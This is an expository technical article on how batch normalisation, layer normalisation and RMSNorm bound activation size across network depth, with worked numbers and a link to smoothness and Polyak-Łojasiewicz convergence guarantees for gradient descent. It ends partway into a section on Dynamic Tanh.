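# How batch and layer normalisation bound activation size across depth, and what this means for training guarantees

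## Signal size in deep networks and what a training guarantee is

Normalisation layers rescale the output of another layer in a neural network to a standard size. The two main kinds, batch normalisation (2015) and layer normalisation (2016), began as practical aids for training deep networks, and almost every large network now contains one of them or a close variant. They also matter to training guarantees, which are theorems that a training procedure reaches good weights, or at least a resting point, within a stated number of steps. The constants in these theorems depend on how large the signals inside the network can become.

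A deep network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a vector of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of adjustable weights, adds a vector of offsets and applies a simple nonlinear function to every coordinate of the result. In notation close to that of the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), layer i computes

aᵢ = φ(Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ),

where a₀ is the network's input, Wᵢ the weight matrix, bᵢ the offsets and φ the nonlinearity. A common choice of φ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The number of layers is the depth, D.

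An activation is the vector aᵢ or any single number in it. The vector's norm, ‖aᵢ‖, is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Vectors in wide layers have large norms because they have many coordinates, so it often helps to divide the norm by the square root of the number of coordinates, which gives the root mean square (RMS). A vector of 4,096 ones has norm 64 and RMS 1.

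Many networks also have residual connections, which add a block's input to its output: aᵢ = aᵢ₋₁ + F(aᵢ₋₁), where the block F is an ordinary layer or a short stack of them. Each block's output is then a correction to the vector that the network carries forward.

The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. For a ReLU layer, it is the weight matrix with each row set to zero where the ReLU returns zero. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the whole network is the product of its layers' Jacobians.

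### Why size compounds

Multiplying a vector by a matrix can lengthen or shorten it, depending on where the vector points. The largest factor by which Wᵢ can lengthen any vector is its largest singular value, or spectral norm; call it sᵢ. ReLU only removes coordinates, so it never lengthens anything. Leaving the offsets aside, layer i multiplies the norm by at most sᵢ, and the whole network satisfies

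‖output‖ ≤ s₁ × s₂ × … × s_D × ‖input‖.

Products of many similar factors behave badly. If every layer multiplies the norm by the same amount, the signal ends up at these multiples of its original size:

| Factor per layer | After 10 layers | After 50 layers | After 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.00003 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 117 | 13,800 |
| 1.5 | 58 | 640 million | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

If each layer makes the signal ten per cent larger, the growth is harmless over ten layers but serious over 50. If each layer multiplies the signal by 1.5, a signal that starts at 1 overflows the standard 16-bit floating-point format at the 28th layer, where it passes the format's largest number, 65,504. Shrinkage is also damaging. With a factor of 0.9 per layer, only half a per cent of the signal remains after 50 layers, and the differences between inputs shrink too.

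The same product limits how sensitive the network is to changes in its input. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, or formally the smallest C with ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ C‖x − y‖ for all x and y. For multiplication by a matrix, C is the largest singular value. For a chain of layers whose nonlinearities have Lipschitz constant 1, as ReLU does, C is at most s₁ × s₂ × … × s_D, which the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) derives from the rule for composing functions. The offsets don't affect this bound because they cancel when one output is subtracted from another. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) gives a more general version that replaces each sᵢ with the largest norm of the layer's Jacobian over all inputs. The norm of the whole network's Jacobian at any single input gives a lower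 bound, since the Lipschitz constant cannot be smaller than the sensitivity at one point.

The product can be far too high a bound. It is exact only when each layer's output points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. For example, in a network on two coordinates, the odd layers might double the first coordinate and halve the second, while the even layers do the reverse. Every layer has largest singular value 2, so over 50 layers the bound is 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵. But each pair of layers cancels out, so any input with positive coordinates comes through unchanged. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the product as arguably the most popular bound for large networks, but potentially "overly conservative". People still use it because computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, as *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network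 Architectures* (2019) notes, so nobody expects an efficient method that works for every network.

### What random initialisation fixes, and for how long

Training starts from random weights, and choosing their variance well keeps the average signal steady. If a layer has n inputs (its fan-in) and independent weights with mean zero and variance v, each coordinate of Wa is a sum of n products, and its mean square is nv times that of the incoming activations. If the weights also have a symmetric distribution, ReLU then halves this mean square on average. Each layer therefore multiplies the mean squared activation by nv/2, and setting v = 2/n makes that factor 1.

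Hanin and Rolnick (2018), in *How to Start Training*, proved that this holds for any fixed input to a fully connected ReLU network, and that the mean squared activation grows exponentially with depth for larger variances and decays exponentially for smaller ones. With v = 1/n, another common choice at the time, the mean square halves at every layer and falls by a factor of about 10¹⁵ over 50 layers. The Keras software library at the time drew its weights from a normal distribution cut off at two standard deviations, which leaves only about 77.4 per cent of the variance. Even if the variance was correct before the cut, the mean square falls over 50 layers to 0.774⁵⁰, or about 2.7 millionths, of its starting value.

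They also tested whether this affects training. They trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and counted the passes through the data needed to reach 20 per cent accuracy. This threshold was deliberately low, to show only whether learning had begun. Networks with exploding or vanishing activations often struggled to reach it. With the right variance, a 100-layer network reached it faster than a ten-layer one.

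Activation size can vary widely in individual networks even when the average is steady. Hanin and Rolnick showed that the expected variation in squared activation size from layer to layer is exponential in the sum of the reciprocals of the layer widths. For 50 hidden layers, that sum is 5 if each layer has width 10 and 0.05 if each has width 1,000. Activation size therefore varies much more in narrow deep networks than in wide ones, even when the weights have the correct variance. In residual networks where a small factor scales each block's contribution before the addition, the mean squared size grows exponentially in the sum of those factors, so the factors have to shrink as the network gets deeper to keep the size bounded.

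These results are averages over random weights, and the first training step makes the weights non-random. The gradient of the loss (the number that measures the network's error) with respect to a weight is the activation entering through that weight multiplied by an error signal from later layers. For a single example with incoming activation a and error signal δ, a gradient step of size η changes the layer's response to that same example by −η‖a‖²δ. The update is aligned with the layer's incoming activation, a dependence that the initialisation argument rules out, and its effect scales with the square of the activation's norm.

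Initialisation balances the factors by which the layers scale the signal, but nothing in the architecture described so far restores that balance if training upsets it. For example, if training enlarges every weight matrix by five per cent, the output of a 50-layer ReLU network without offsets grows by a factor of 1.05⁵⁰, or about 11.5, for every input.

Normalisation bounds the size of the signal by measuring it and dividing by that measurement at every step of training. Batch normalisation subtracts each feature's mean over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation over the same batch. Layer normalisation does the same for each example separately, using the mean and standard deviation over the layer's features.

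### The constants in a convergence proof

To connect signal size with training, collect all the weights and offsets of the network into one long vector θ, and write f(θ) for the loss over the training data. Gradient descent repeats the update

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇f(θₜ),

where ∇f is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the step size.

A gradient describes the loss only near the current parameters, so a proof needs a limit on how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. This limit is the gradient's Lipschitz constant, called the smoothness constant L, which is the smallest number such that ‖∇f(θ) − ∇f(θ′)‖ ≤ L‖θ − θ′‖ for all θ and θ′. L bounds the curvature of the loss. It also limits the step size η. For example, if f(θ) = Lθ²/2 in one dimension, each gradient descent update multiplies θ by 1 − ηL. A step size of 1/L reaches the minimum in one update,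 but with any step size above 2/L, each update overshoots by more than the last and θ diverges.

For a general smooth function, a step of size 1/L guarantees a decrease:

f(θₜ₊₁) ≤ f(θₜ) − ‖∇f(θₜ)‖²/(2L).

The first standard theorem follows by adding this up. Suppose the loss can never fall below some value f_inf. The total decrease over any number of steps is then at most f(θ₀) − f_inf, so the squared gradient norms along the way sum to at most 2L(f(θ₀) − f_inf). They cannot all stay above ε² for long. Within

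2L(f(θ₀) − f_inf)/ε²

steps, rounded up, gradient descent visits a point where the gradient has norm at most ε. Such a point is ε-stationary. The argument makes no use of convexity, so it does not matter how many hills and valleys the loss has. The price is in the numbers. If the loss starts 2 above its floor, L is 100 and ε is 0.01, the guarantee is four million steps, and a tenfold larger L makes it forty million.

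A stationary point may be a poor one, such as a saddle or a high plateau. *Mathematics of Data Science* has a neat example in the function ε log(1 + eˣ), whose slope is below ε everywhere, including at points arbitrarily far above its lowest value. Reaching a global minimum takes a further assumption. The usual one is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality, which Polyak and Łojasiewicz published separately in 1963. It requires that for some μ > 0 and every θ,

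½‖∇f(θ)‖² ≥ μ(f(θ) − f*),

where f* is the lowest value of the loss. In words, the gradient can be small only where the loss is already nearly optimal, so every stationary point is a global minimum. The function need not be convex and may have many minima. A standard example is x² + 3sin²x, which has stretches of downward curvature and satisfies the inequality with μ = 1/32.

The second theorem takes one more line. Putting the inequality into the guaranteed decrease shows that each step of size 1/L removes at least a fraction μ/L of the remaining gap, so

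f(θₜ) − f* ≤ (1 − μ/L)ᵗ(f(θ₀) − f*).

Polyak proved this first, and Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, gave the short proof and made the inequality popular in machine learning. Optimisation researchers call the rate linear because the number of correct digits grows in proportion to the number of steps. The number of steps needed depends on the ratio L/μ. Reducing the gap a thousandfold takes about 690 steps when the ratio is 100 and about seven million when it is a million. Abbaszadehpeivasti, de Klerk and Zamani (2022), in *Conditions for linear convergence of the gradient method for non-convex optimization*, showed that for smooth functions the inequality is necessary as well as sufficient for linear convergence to the optimal value, so the assumption is hard to weaken.

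Real training estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, which adds noise. With a constant step size α below 1/(2μ), Karimi and colleagues proved that the expected gap shrinks at a linear rate down to a floor of LC²α/(4μ). Here μ and L are the same constants as before, and C² bounds the mean squared gradient of single examples. The bound C² can hold only in a limited region, because the inequality implies that gradients grow without limit as the loss does.

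### Where deep networks fall short of the assumptions

Neither assumption holds for a deep network over all possible weights. Ordinary networks have stationary points that are not global minima, which rules out the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026) list this among the main criticisms of the condition in their ten-year retrospective, *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*. They also point to work showing that local versions can hold. The early results needed very wide networks, a squared-error loss and enough capacity to fit the training data exactly, but later ones relaxed these requirements. An equally important criticism on their list is that μ can be arbitrarily small. Over any practical number of steps, a linear rate with a tiny μ may be slower than the ordinary sublinear rate for convex functions.

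Smoothness fails because of the product of norms. (ReLU's kink at zero also breaks it, in a milder way.) Suppose a network has 50 layers with one weight each, so that the output is w₅₀ × … × w₁ × x, and let the loss be half the squared error. The second derivative of the loss with respect to w₁ is the square of w₅₀ × … × w₂ × x. With x = 1, this is about 11,000 when every weight is 1.1 and about 2 × 10¹⁷ when every weight is 1.5. L must be at least this large on any region that includes those weights, so a step size of 1/L would be too small to be useful in practice in the second case. Since the weights can be arbitrarily large, no finite L covers them all, and the theorems apply only inside a region that training does not leave. Roulet and Harchaoui (2020), in *An Elementary Approach to Convergence Guarantees of Optimization Algorithms for Deep Networks*, compute such constants layer by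 layer for realistic architectures.

Normalisation stops the signal from compounding, but this does not by itself repair the guarantees, because bounding how large an output is does not bound how fast it changes. Labatie (2019), in *Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks*, found that at initialisation, batch-normalised networks without residual connections still develop pathologies with depth, including a sensitivity to input noise that can grow exponentially. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) shows that in normalised networks, the Lipschitz constants with respect to the input and to the weights can both grow exponentially with depth. Besides these two constants, there are the smoothness constant L and the Polyak-Łojasiewicz constant μ, and the remaining question is which of the four normalisation controls, and for which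 weights.

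## How batch normalisation fixes the size of a layer's output

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced batch normalisation and placed it between a layer's weight matrix and its nonlinearity. It treats every feature, meaning every coordinate of the vector Wa, separately. If x₁, …, x_m are the values of one feature for the m examples in the batch, the layer computes

μ = (x₁ + … + x_m)/m

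v = ((x₁ − μ)² + … + (x_m − μ)²)/m

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μ)/√(v + ε)

yᵢ = γzᵢ + β.

Here μ and v are the mean and variance over the batch, and the stabiliser ε is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero when all the examples have the same value. The network learns the gain γ and the bias β in the last line along with its weights, with one pair for each feature. Ioffe and Szegedy included them so that normalisation would not restrict what the layer can represent. If the gain equals the standard deviation and the bias equals the mean, the last line gives back the original values.

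For example, the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 have mean 5 and variance 5. Normalising them without a stabiliser gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and normalising 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 gives the same result. Subtracting the mean also removes any offset that the layer adds before normalisation, so batch-normalised layers usually leave the offset out and rely on β.

Convolutional layers, which process images, apply the same small set of weights at every position, so each feature is a map of p × q values per image. To treat all positions alike, batch normalisation counts each one as a separate example. For a batch of m images, it computes one mean and one variance from all m × p × q values of a feature and learns one gain and one bias for the whole map. With 128 images and maps of 32 × 32, each mean is an average of 131,072 numbers.

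### Why normalised numbers cannot be large

Let n be the number of values that share a mean and variance, so n is m in an ordinary layer and m × p × q in a convolutional one. If we ignore the stabiliser for now and the values are not all equal, the normalised values z₁, …, z_n have mean 0 and variance 1. This alone limits their size in two ways.

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Since the mean is 0, the squares themselves average 1, and

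z₁² + … + z_n² = n.

This is an equality, so it rules out shrinkage as well as growth. The other limit applies to single values. Pick any one of the numbers and call it t. All n numbers sum to zero, so the other n − 1 sum to −t. Numbers with a fixed sum have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal, which here means that each is −t/(n − 1). Their squares therefore add up to at least t²/(n − 1), and

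n ≥ t² + t²/(n − 1) = t²n/(n − 1).

It follows that t² ≤ n − 1, so no normalised value is larger than √(n − 1) in either direction.

An output reaches this cap when n − 1 examples in the batch have the same value and one differs. In a batch of 32, the differing value becomes 5.57 or −5.57, and the others become 0.18 with the opposite sign. These outputs are the same whether the differing value was originally 1 away from the rest or a million away.

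Neither figure depends on the size of the incoming values or the layer's position in the network. Chiley, Sharapov and colleagues (2019) make the same point in *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* with the slightly looser bound √n, which rules out exponential growth with depth because it does not depend on depth.

The cap on single values is weak when n is large, rising from 16 for a batch of 256 to 362 for the convolutional example above. The sum of squares is more informative because it limits how many values can be large at once. For any n, at most 1% of the values can have a magnitude of 10 or more, since otherwise the squares would average more than 1.

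Adding the gain and bias changes the constants. The squares of the outputs yᵢ average exactly γ² + β², and no output exceeds |γ|√(n − 1) + |β| in size. Training can therefore still make a layer's output large by raising γ or β, but it has to do so in that layer. A large gain in one layer does not carry over to the output of the next normalisation, which divides it out again. (Residual connections complicate this, because they add outputs together.)

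For a layer with d features, gains of 1 and biases of 0, the squared norm of the output vector averages d over the batch. Batch normalisation fixes this average, but individual examples can still differ widely in size. If all but one of the m examples in a batch are identical before normalisation, and the remaining example differs from them in every feature, that example's output has an RMS of √(m − 1). In a batch of 32, this is 5.57, while the other 31 examples each have an RMS of 0.18.

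### The stabiliser and the smallest batch

Including the stabiliser ε multiplies every normalised value by √(v/(v + ε)), which is always below 1, so the cap of √(n − 1) on each value's magnitude still holds. The squares now sum to nv/(v + ε), which is less than n.

With ε = 10⁻⁵, the shrinkage is negligible for a feature with variance 1. A feature with variance 10⁻⁵ comes out at 71 per cent of full size, and one with variance 10⁻⁷ at 10 per cent. The upper bounds therefore still hold in practice, but batch normalisation protects less against vanishing signals when the incoming variance is not much larger than ε.

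Without the stabiliser ε, normalising a batch of two different values removes everything except which one is larger. Both values lie at the same distance from their mean, and that distance is also their standard deviation, so the larger always becomes 1 and the smaller −1. The pair 3 and 3.001 gives the same output as −1,000 and 1,000. As Chiley and colleagues point out, the output of a fully connected layer is then constant except where the two values swap order, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and cannot guide training. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the pair 3 and 3.001 becomes ±0.16, so a little information about the size of the original difference remains.

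### What happens to activations without the correction

In *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018), Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues trained a 110-layer residual network with and without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With batch normalisation, the network trained in 165 passes through the data at an initial step size of 0.1. Without it, they had to reduce the step size to 0.0001, and training took more than 2,000 passes.

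To find out why larger steps failed, they counted a network as diverging once its loss on a batch exceeded 1,000, a level from which none of their networks recovered acceptable accuracy. They then found the single update that caused the divergence, applied it gradually and recorded the means and variances of the features in layers 8, 44 and 80. Both grew to values orders of magnitude larger in the higher layers than in the early ones.

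Some of this growth was present before training. In the freshly initialised network without normalisation, means and variances rose almost exponentially with depth, and inputs of standard size produced outputs of up to about 100. Hanin and Rolnick's result on residual networks predicts this kind of growth when blocks add their output without scaling it down. With batch normalisation, means and variances stayed roughly constant across layers.

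Shallower networks without normalisation tolerated larger steps, as one would expect if the growth compounds: 0.1 with 32 layers and 0.01 with 56.

Bjorck and colleagues also tested the two parts of the normalisation separately. Subtracting the mean alone allowed a step size of 0.003, dividing by the standard deviation alone allowed 0.01, and doing both allowed 0.1. The lemma also depends on both. If a layer divides by the standard deviation √v but keeps the mean μ, the squares of its outputs average 1 + μ²/v, which has no upper limit.

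These experiments support a link between bounded activations and large steps, but the bound does not make every step size safe. The normalised network did not diverge at a step size of 3 but diverged at 10. Most of the benefit came from the larger steps. When the researchers trained the normalised network at 0.0001, it did no better than the unnormalised one. Ioffe and Szegedy had seen a similar contrast in 2015 with a much larger image classifier. At a step size of 0.0075, the weights of the original network overflowed, while a batch-normalised version still trained at 0.045.

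Bjorck and colleagues then tried measuring the mean and variance only on every other batch and reusing the latest values in between. The highest step size they could use was 0.01, a tenth of the one in their standard training. On the batches in between, the layer divided by the previous batch's standard deviation, so the lemma did not apply to its output. After training, batch-normalised networks always divide by a standard deviation that was not measured on the current batch.

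### Why the bound disappears at inference

A finished network should give the same answer for an input whatever other inputs arrive with it, and it may receive only one at a time. Batch normalisation therefore keeps running statistics, which are averages of the means and variances it has measured during training. In the standard form that Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) set out in *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks*, the layer updates them after each batch by

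μ̄ ← (1 − α)μ̄ + αμ

v̄ ← (1 − α)v̄ + αv × m/(m − 1).

The factor m/(m − 1) corrects for the tendency of small batches to understate the variance. The weight α is typically 0.1, according to *DeepWeightFlow* (2026), so a batch loses half its influence after about seven updates. At inference, which means using the network after training, the layer computes

y = γ(x − μ̄)/√(v̄ + ε) + β.

Everything here except x is now a constant, so the layer multiplies its input by one fixed number and adds another. This affine map can be merged into the preceding weight matrix, which leaves an ordinary network without normalisation, where the signal can compound from layer to layer. With a running mean of 0 and a running variance of 1, an input of 1,000 comes out as 1,000, whereas during training a batch of 32 would have limited the output to 5.57.

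Part of the guarantee remains if the running statistics μ̄ and v̄ are exactly the mean and variance of the feature that the finished network computes over the whole training set. The lemma then applies with the training set as one large batch. The squares of the normalised values average 1 over the training examples, and with a million examples no single value exceeds about 1,000. But nothing limits the output for a new input, and if the running statistics contain errors, the squares may not average 1 even over the training examples.

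Chiley and colleagues prove a bound for a layer that uses running statistics. If no incoming value exceeds C in size and the running standard deviation never falls below s, then the output stays below 2C/s in size. This bound is proportional to C, so applying it layer after layer again gives a product of per-layer factors.

### How small errors compound

Chiley and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a 100-layer fully connected network with synthetic data. They computed each layer's exact mean and standard deviation from the entire dataset, then changed these values slightly at random before running the network. Even mild noise made the activations grow exponentially with depth. They grew especially fast when the variances were systematically too low, because every layer then enlarged them.

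Scale errors multiply from layer to layer, as they do without normalisation. Ignoring errors in the means, if the variance used to normalise is 10 per cent too low, the signal grows by a factor of 1/√0.9, or 1.054, at each layer and by a factor of 194 over 100 layers. Errors that are equally often too high and too low also cause growth, but much less. If each layer multiplies the signal by a random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, the mean square rises by 1 per cent per layer and reaches 2.7 times its original value after 100 layers.

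Systematic errors can arise in ordinary training because running statistics lag behind the weights. Chiley and colleagues note that weights tend to grow or shrink across the whole network at the start of training and after each change of step size, which biases the estimates in one direction. In an exaggerated example, if every layer's weights grew by 1 per cent per step, the variances would grow by about 2 per cent per step, and with α = 0.1 the running variance would settle 15 per cent below the current one. If inference started at that moment, each layer would enlarge the signal by 8.5 per cent, and 50 layers together would enlarge it by a factor of about 59. The error would not appear during training, because each batch is normalised with its own statistics.

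Using running statistics can reduce accuracy substantially in the middle of training but only slightly at the end. Wu and Johnson (2021), in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, trained a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, with 8,192 images per step. After 30 passes through the data, the network's error rate was 52.8 per cent with running statistics. When they froze the weights and remeasured the statistics on 10,000 images, the error rate fell to 39.4 per cent. After 100 passes, when the step size was small and the weights had settled, the error rate was 24.0 per cent with running statistics and 23.7 per cent with remeasured ones. Remeasuring after every pass takes roughly half a per cent of the computation used for training.

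### Recent evidence on stale statistics

Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that the mismatch between running and current statistics persists where the weights or inputs keep changing. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, reproduced a model that predicts how a simple simulated environment changes. On the same held-out data, its prediction loss was 4.60 with running statistics and 0.015 with batch statistics. One layer had a running variance of about 0.00019. Dividing by its square root multiplies any mismatch between stored and current values by 72, and a squared-error loss squares that factor. Remeasuring the running statistics without changing the weights reduced the loss to 0.0086.

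A small running variance was not enough to cause the failure. Another of Singh's saved models amplified mismatches by a factor of 78 but showed no gap, because its step size had fallen to 10⁻⁷ and the running statistics had caught up. The original developers' released model had a running variance 89 times larger in the same layer, and its loss differed by only 9 per cent between the two modes. Singh trained each configuration once, so the size of the gap may vary between runs, but the cause is clear from the repair.

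In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting, the inputs it receives change as its behaviour changes. *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Palenicek, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent called C51 on 26 Atari games. C51 learns from targets computed by a periodically updated copy of its network. When the copy used running statistics, the agent's score averaged over training was 48 per cent of that of an agent without normalisation. When it used batch statistics, the score was 154 per cent. Between these two figures, the score rose steadily as the running statistics followed the current batch more closely. These game scores show that stale statistics are harmful here, but they don't measure activation size and so don't show that activations exploded.

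*CaRe-BN* (2025) explains that errors in the running statistics usually matter less in supervised learning, because these statistics aren't used to compute the gradients and so the errors don't disturb training. But an agent that uses inaccurate statistics to choose its actions also collects worse data to learn from.

Differences between training and inference can make the stored statistics wrong even when the weights have stopped changing. Dropout, for example, sets a random fraction p of activations to zero during training and scales up the rest to preserve the mean. This adds variance that disappears when dropout is switched off. *Correcting the Dropout-LayerNorm Expectation Gap Improves Protein Structure Models* (2026) derives that a feature with mean μ and variance σ² without dropout has a running variance of (σ² + pμ²)/(1 − p). With p = 0.1 and a mean equal to the standard deviation,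 the output at inference has only 90 per cent of the intended standard deviation. A formula based on the stored values can correct this error. Switching units off permanently after training causes a similar mismatch, which according to *Switchable Activation Networks* (2026) can destabilise the additions in residual networks.

The usual remedy is to recalibrate by running data through the fixed network and storing new averages, as Wu and Johnson and Singh did. *Image Generation with a Sphere Encoder* (2026) found that explicit recalibration was not strictly necessary for an image generator, but the version without it still avoided stale values by clearing the old statistics and updating them during generation.

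Recalibration corrects the averages for the data it uses, but the layer remains an affine map with no limit on its output. Chiley and colleagues restored a limit with a step they call layer scaling. After normalising each feature with running statistics, they take all d features y₁, …, y_d of a single example and divide them by

ζ = √((y₁² + … + y_d²)/d).

The resulting vector has RMS 1 and norm √d, however wrong the running statistics are, so errors in scale can no longer build up from layer to layer. This makes it possible to train with running statistics and one example at a time. In a single run on ImageNet, a 50-layer residual network trained this way reached 76.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 76.4 per cent with batch normalisation.

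## How layer normalisation and RMSNorm bound each example separately

Layer normalisation takes its mean and variance from the features of a single example, so it needs neither a batch nor stored averages. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced it partly for networks that batch normalisation doesn't suit, such as those that train on very small batches or read sequences of varying length. If x₁, …, x_d are the d features of one example, the layer computes

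μ = (x₁ + … + x_d)/d

v = ((x₁ − μ)² + … + (x_d − μ)²)/d

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μ)/√(v + ε)

yᵢ = γᵢzᵢ + βᵢ.

Layer normalisation computes one mean μ and one variance v over all the features of an example, while each feature has its own learned gain γᵢ and bias βᵢ. Batch normalisation uses the same formulas but computes a mean and variance for each feature over the examples in a batch.

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction of the mean and divides by the RMS:

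yᵢ = γᵢxᵢ/√((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d + ε).

A bias can follow RMSNorm too. Without the gain and the stabiliser, RMSNorm is the layer scaling that Chiley and colleagues added to their version of batch normalisation. Zhang and Sennrich suspected that layer normalisation works because it controls scale, and that subtracting the mean mostly adds computing time. They tested this on an English-to-German translation model. On a standard measure of translation quality, where higher is better, the model scored 21.7 without normalisation, 22.6 with layer normalisation and 22.4 with RMSNorm. A thousand training steps took 665 seconds with layer normalisation and 501 with RMSNorm.

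### Every example lands on a sphere

We ignore the stabiliser for now. Layer normalisation first subtracts the mean, which moves x to the nearest point in the (d − 1)-dimensional subspace of vectors whose coordinates sum to zero. It then divides by the standard deviation, which is the length of the resulting vector divided by √d, so the output has length √d. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) derives from these two steps that layer normalisation puts every example on a sphere of radius √d inside the zero-mean subspace. RMSNorm skips the first step and puts every example on a sphere of the same radius in the full space. With 4,096 features, the radius is 64.

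A small example is easy to check by hand. The vector (100, 0, 0, 0) has mean 25, so the deviations are 75, −25, −25 and −25. Their squares average (5,625 + 3 × 625)/4 = 1,875, and the standard deviation is 43.3. Layer normalisation therefore returns about

(1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58),

which has length 2, the square root of 4. The first coordinate is √3, the largest value that any coordinate can take, by the same lemma that capped the values in a batch at √(n − 1). Multiplying the input by a million multiplies the deviations and the standard deviation by a million as well, so the output stays the same. RMSNorm divides (100, 0, 0, 0) by its RMS of 50 and returns (2, 0, 0, 0). Its coordinates can reach √d, because they don't have to sum to zero.

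The two methods differ when all the features share a large offset. Adding 1,000 to every coordinate of the example does not change the output of layer normalisation. RMSNorm turns (1,100, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000) into about (1.07, 0.97, 0.97, 0.97), so the offset accounts for nearly all of the output vector's length and the first feature is only slightly larger than the others.

Both methods fix the total length of an example's feature vector, so one large feature shrinks the others. Layer normalisation turns (1,000, 1, 2, 3) into about (1.732, −0.580, −0.577, −0.575). The gaps of 1 between the last three features shrink to about 0.002, whereas 1, 2 and 3 on their own would have become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Batch normalisation avoids this problem by dividing each feature by its own standard deviation. As Ba and colleagues point out, batch normalisation cancels any rescaling of the weights that produce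 a single feature, while layer normalisation cancels only a rescaling of the whole weight matrix.

The radius also affects how well the model performs. Zhang and Sennrich also tried dividing by the Euclidean norm, which puts every example on a sphere of radius 1. That version of the translation model scored 20.7, lower than the version without normalisation, even though its activations had a tighter bound.

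### The bound with gain and bias

The gains stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid. For RMSNorm, its semi-axes have lengths √d × |γᵢ|, as Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) show in *Sphere Retraction Normalizations*, and it remains a sphere only if all the gains have the same absolute value. Multiplying each coordinate by its gain can lengthen a vector by at most the largest absolute gain, and adding the bias vector β can lengthen it by at most ‖β‖. For both methods, then,

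‖y‖ ≤ √d × maxᵢ|γᵢ| + ‖β‖.

In the four-coordinate example, a gain of 5 on the first coordinate and 1 on the others gives (8.66, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58). This vector has norm 8.72, which is below the bound of 10.

If the next layer multiplies y by a weight matrix W with largest singular value s and adds offsets b, the result satisfies

‖Wy + b‖ ≤ s(√d × maxᵢ|γᵢ| + ‖β‖) + ‖b‖.

With 4,096 features, gains of 1, no biases or offsets, and s = 2, the norm is at most 128. The same bound holds in the second layer and the two-hundredth, because it doesn't depend on the singular values of earlier weight matrices.

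The bounds depend on the gains, biases and weights, which neither method limits. Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, think the gains are the likely source of large outputs in the deeper layers of trained language models. Their own design keeps each neuron's incoming weight vector at length 1 or less, so a matrix with r rows has a largest singular value of at most √r. They report that it converges up to 40 per cent faster than a comparable standard model, with less than 3 per cent more time per step.

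### Why the bound also holds at inference

Layer normalisation normalises each example without using any others. As Ba and colleagues emphasise, it also performs the same computation during and after training. RMSNorm shares both properties.

The bound therefore holds for every input, including random noise and adversarial inputs, whereas batch normalisation loses its bound at inference.

This independence suits Transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A Transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector. It normalises each vector separately, so the bound doesn't depend on the number of tokens in the text. Other parts of the network mix information between tokens, but they can't change the length that normalisation gives each vector.

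### Very small inputs

Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, works out the geometry with the stabiliser included. It shrinks the output by the same factor as in batch normalisation. Before gain and bias, the norm is

√d × √(v/(v + ε)),

so examples land inside the sphere, though usually very close to its surface. With the common default ε = 10⁻⁵, the output for (100, 0, 0, 0) falls short of length 2 by less than three parts in a billion. The input (0.001, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (0.23, −0.08, −0.08, −0.08), with norm 0.27. An input whose coordinates are all equal becomes zero.

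The stabiliser also limits how sharply the output can change. Without it, (0.001, 0, 0, 0) and (−0.001, 0, 0, 0) would land on opposite sides of the sphere, 4 apart, although the inputs are only 0.002 apart. That is a ratio of 2,000, and it would grow without limit as the inputs approached zero. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the outputs are 0.54 apart and the ratio is 271. Than (2025), in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*, proves that the largest singular value of the layer's Jacobian is at most 1/√(v + ε) before the gains are applied. It can therefore never exceed 1/√ε, or about 316 with the default stabiliser, which is a loose limit for a single layer.

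### Squashing each coordinate instead

Another way to bound activations is to pass every coordinate through a function that levels off. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, arrived at one by plotting layer normalisation's outputs against its inputs in trained Transformers. For a single token, the points lie on a straight line. Tokens with larger variance have flatter lines, and in deeper layers the points for many tokens together form an S-shaped curve. About 99 per cent of the values lay in the nearly straight middle of the curve. The researchers imitated this shape with the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which rises from −1 to 1, and called the result Dynamic Tanh:

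yᵢ = γᵢ tanh(αxᵢ) + βᵢ.

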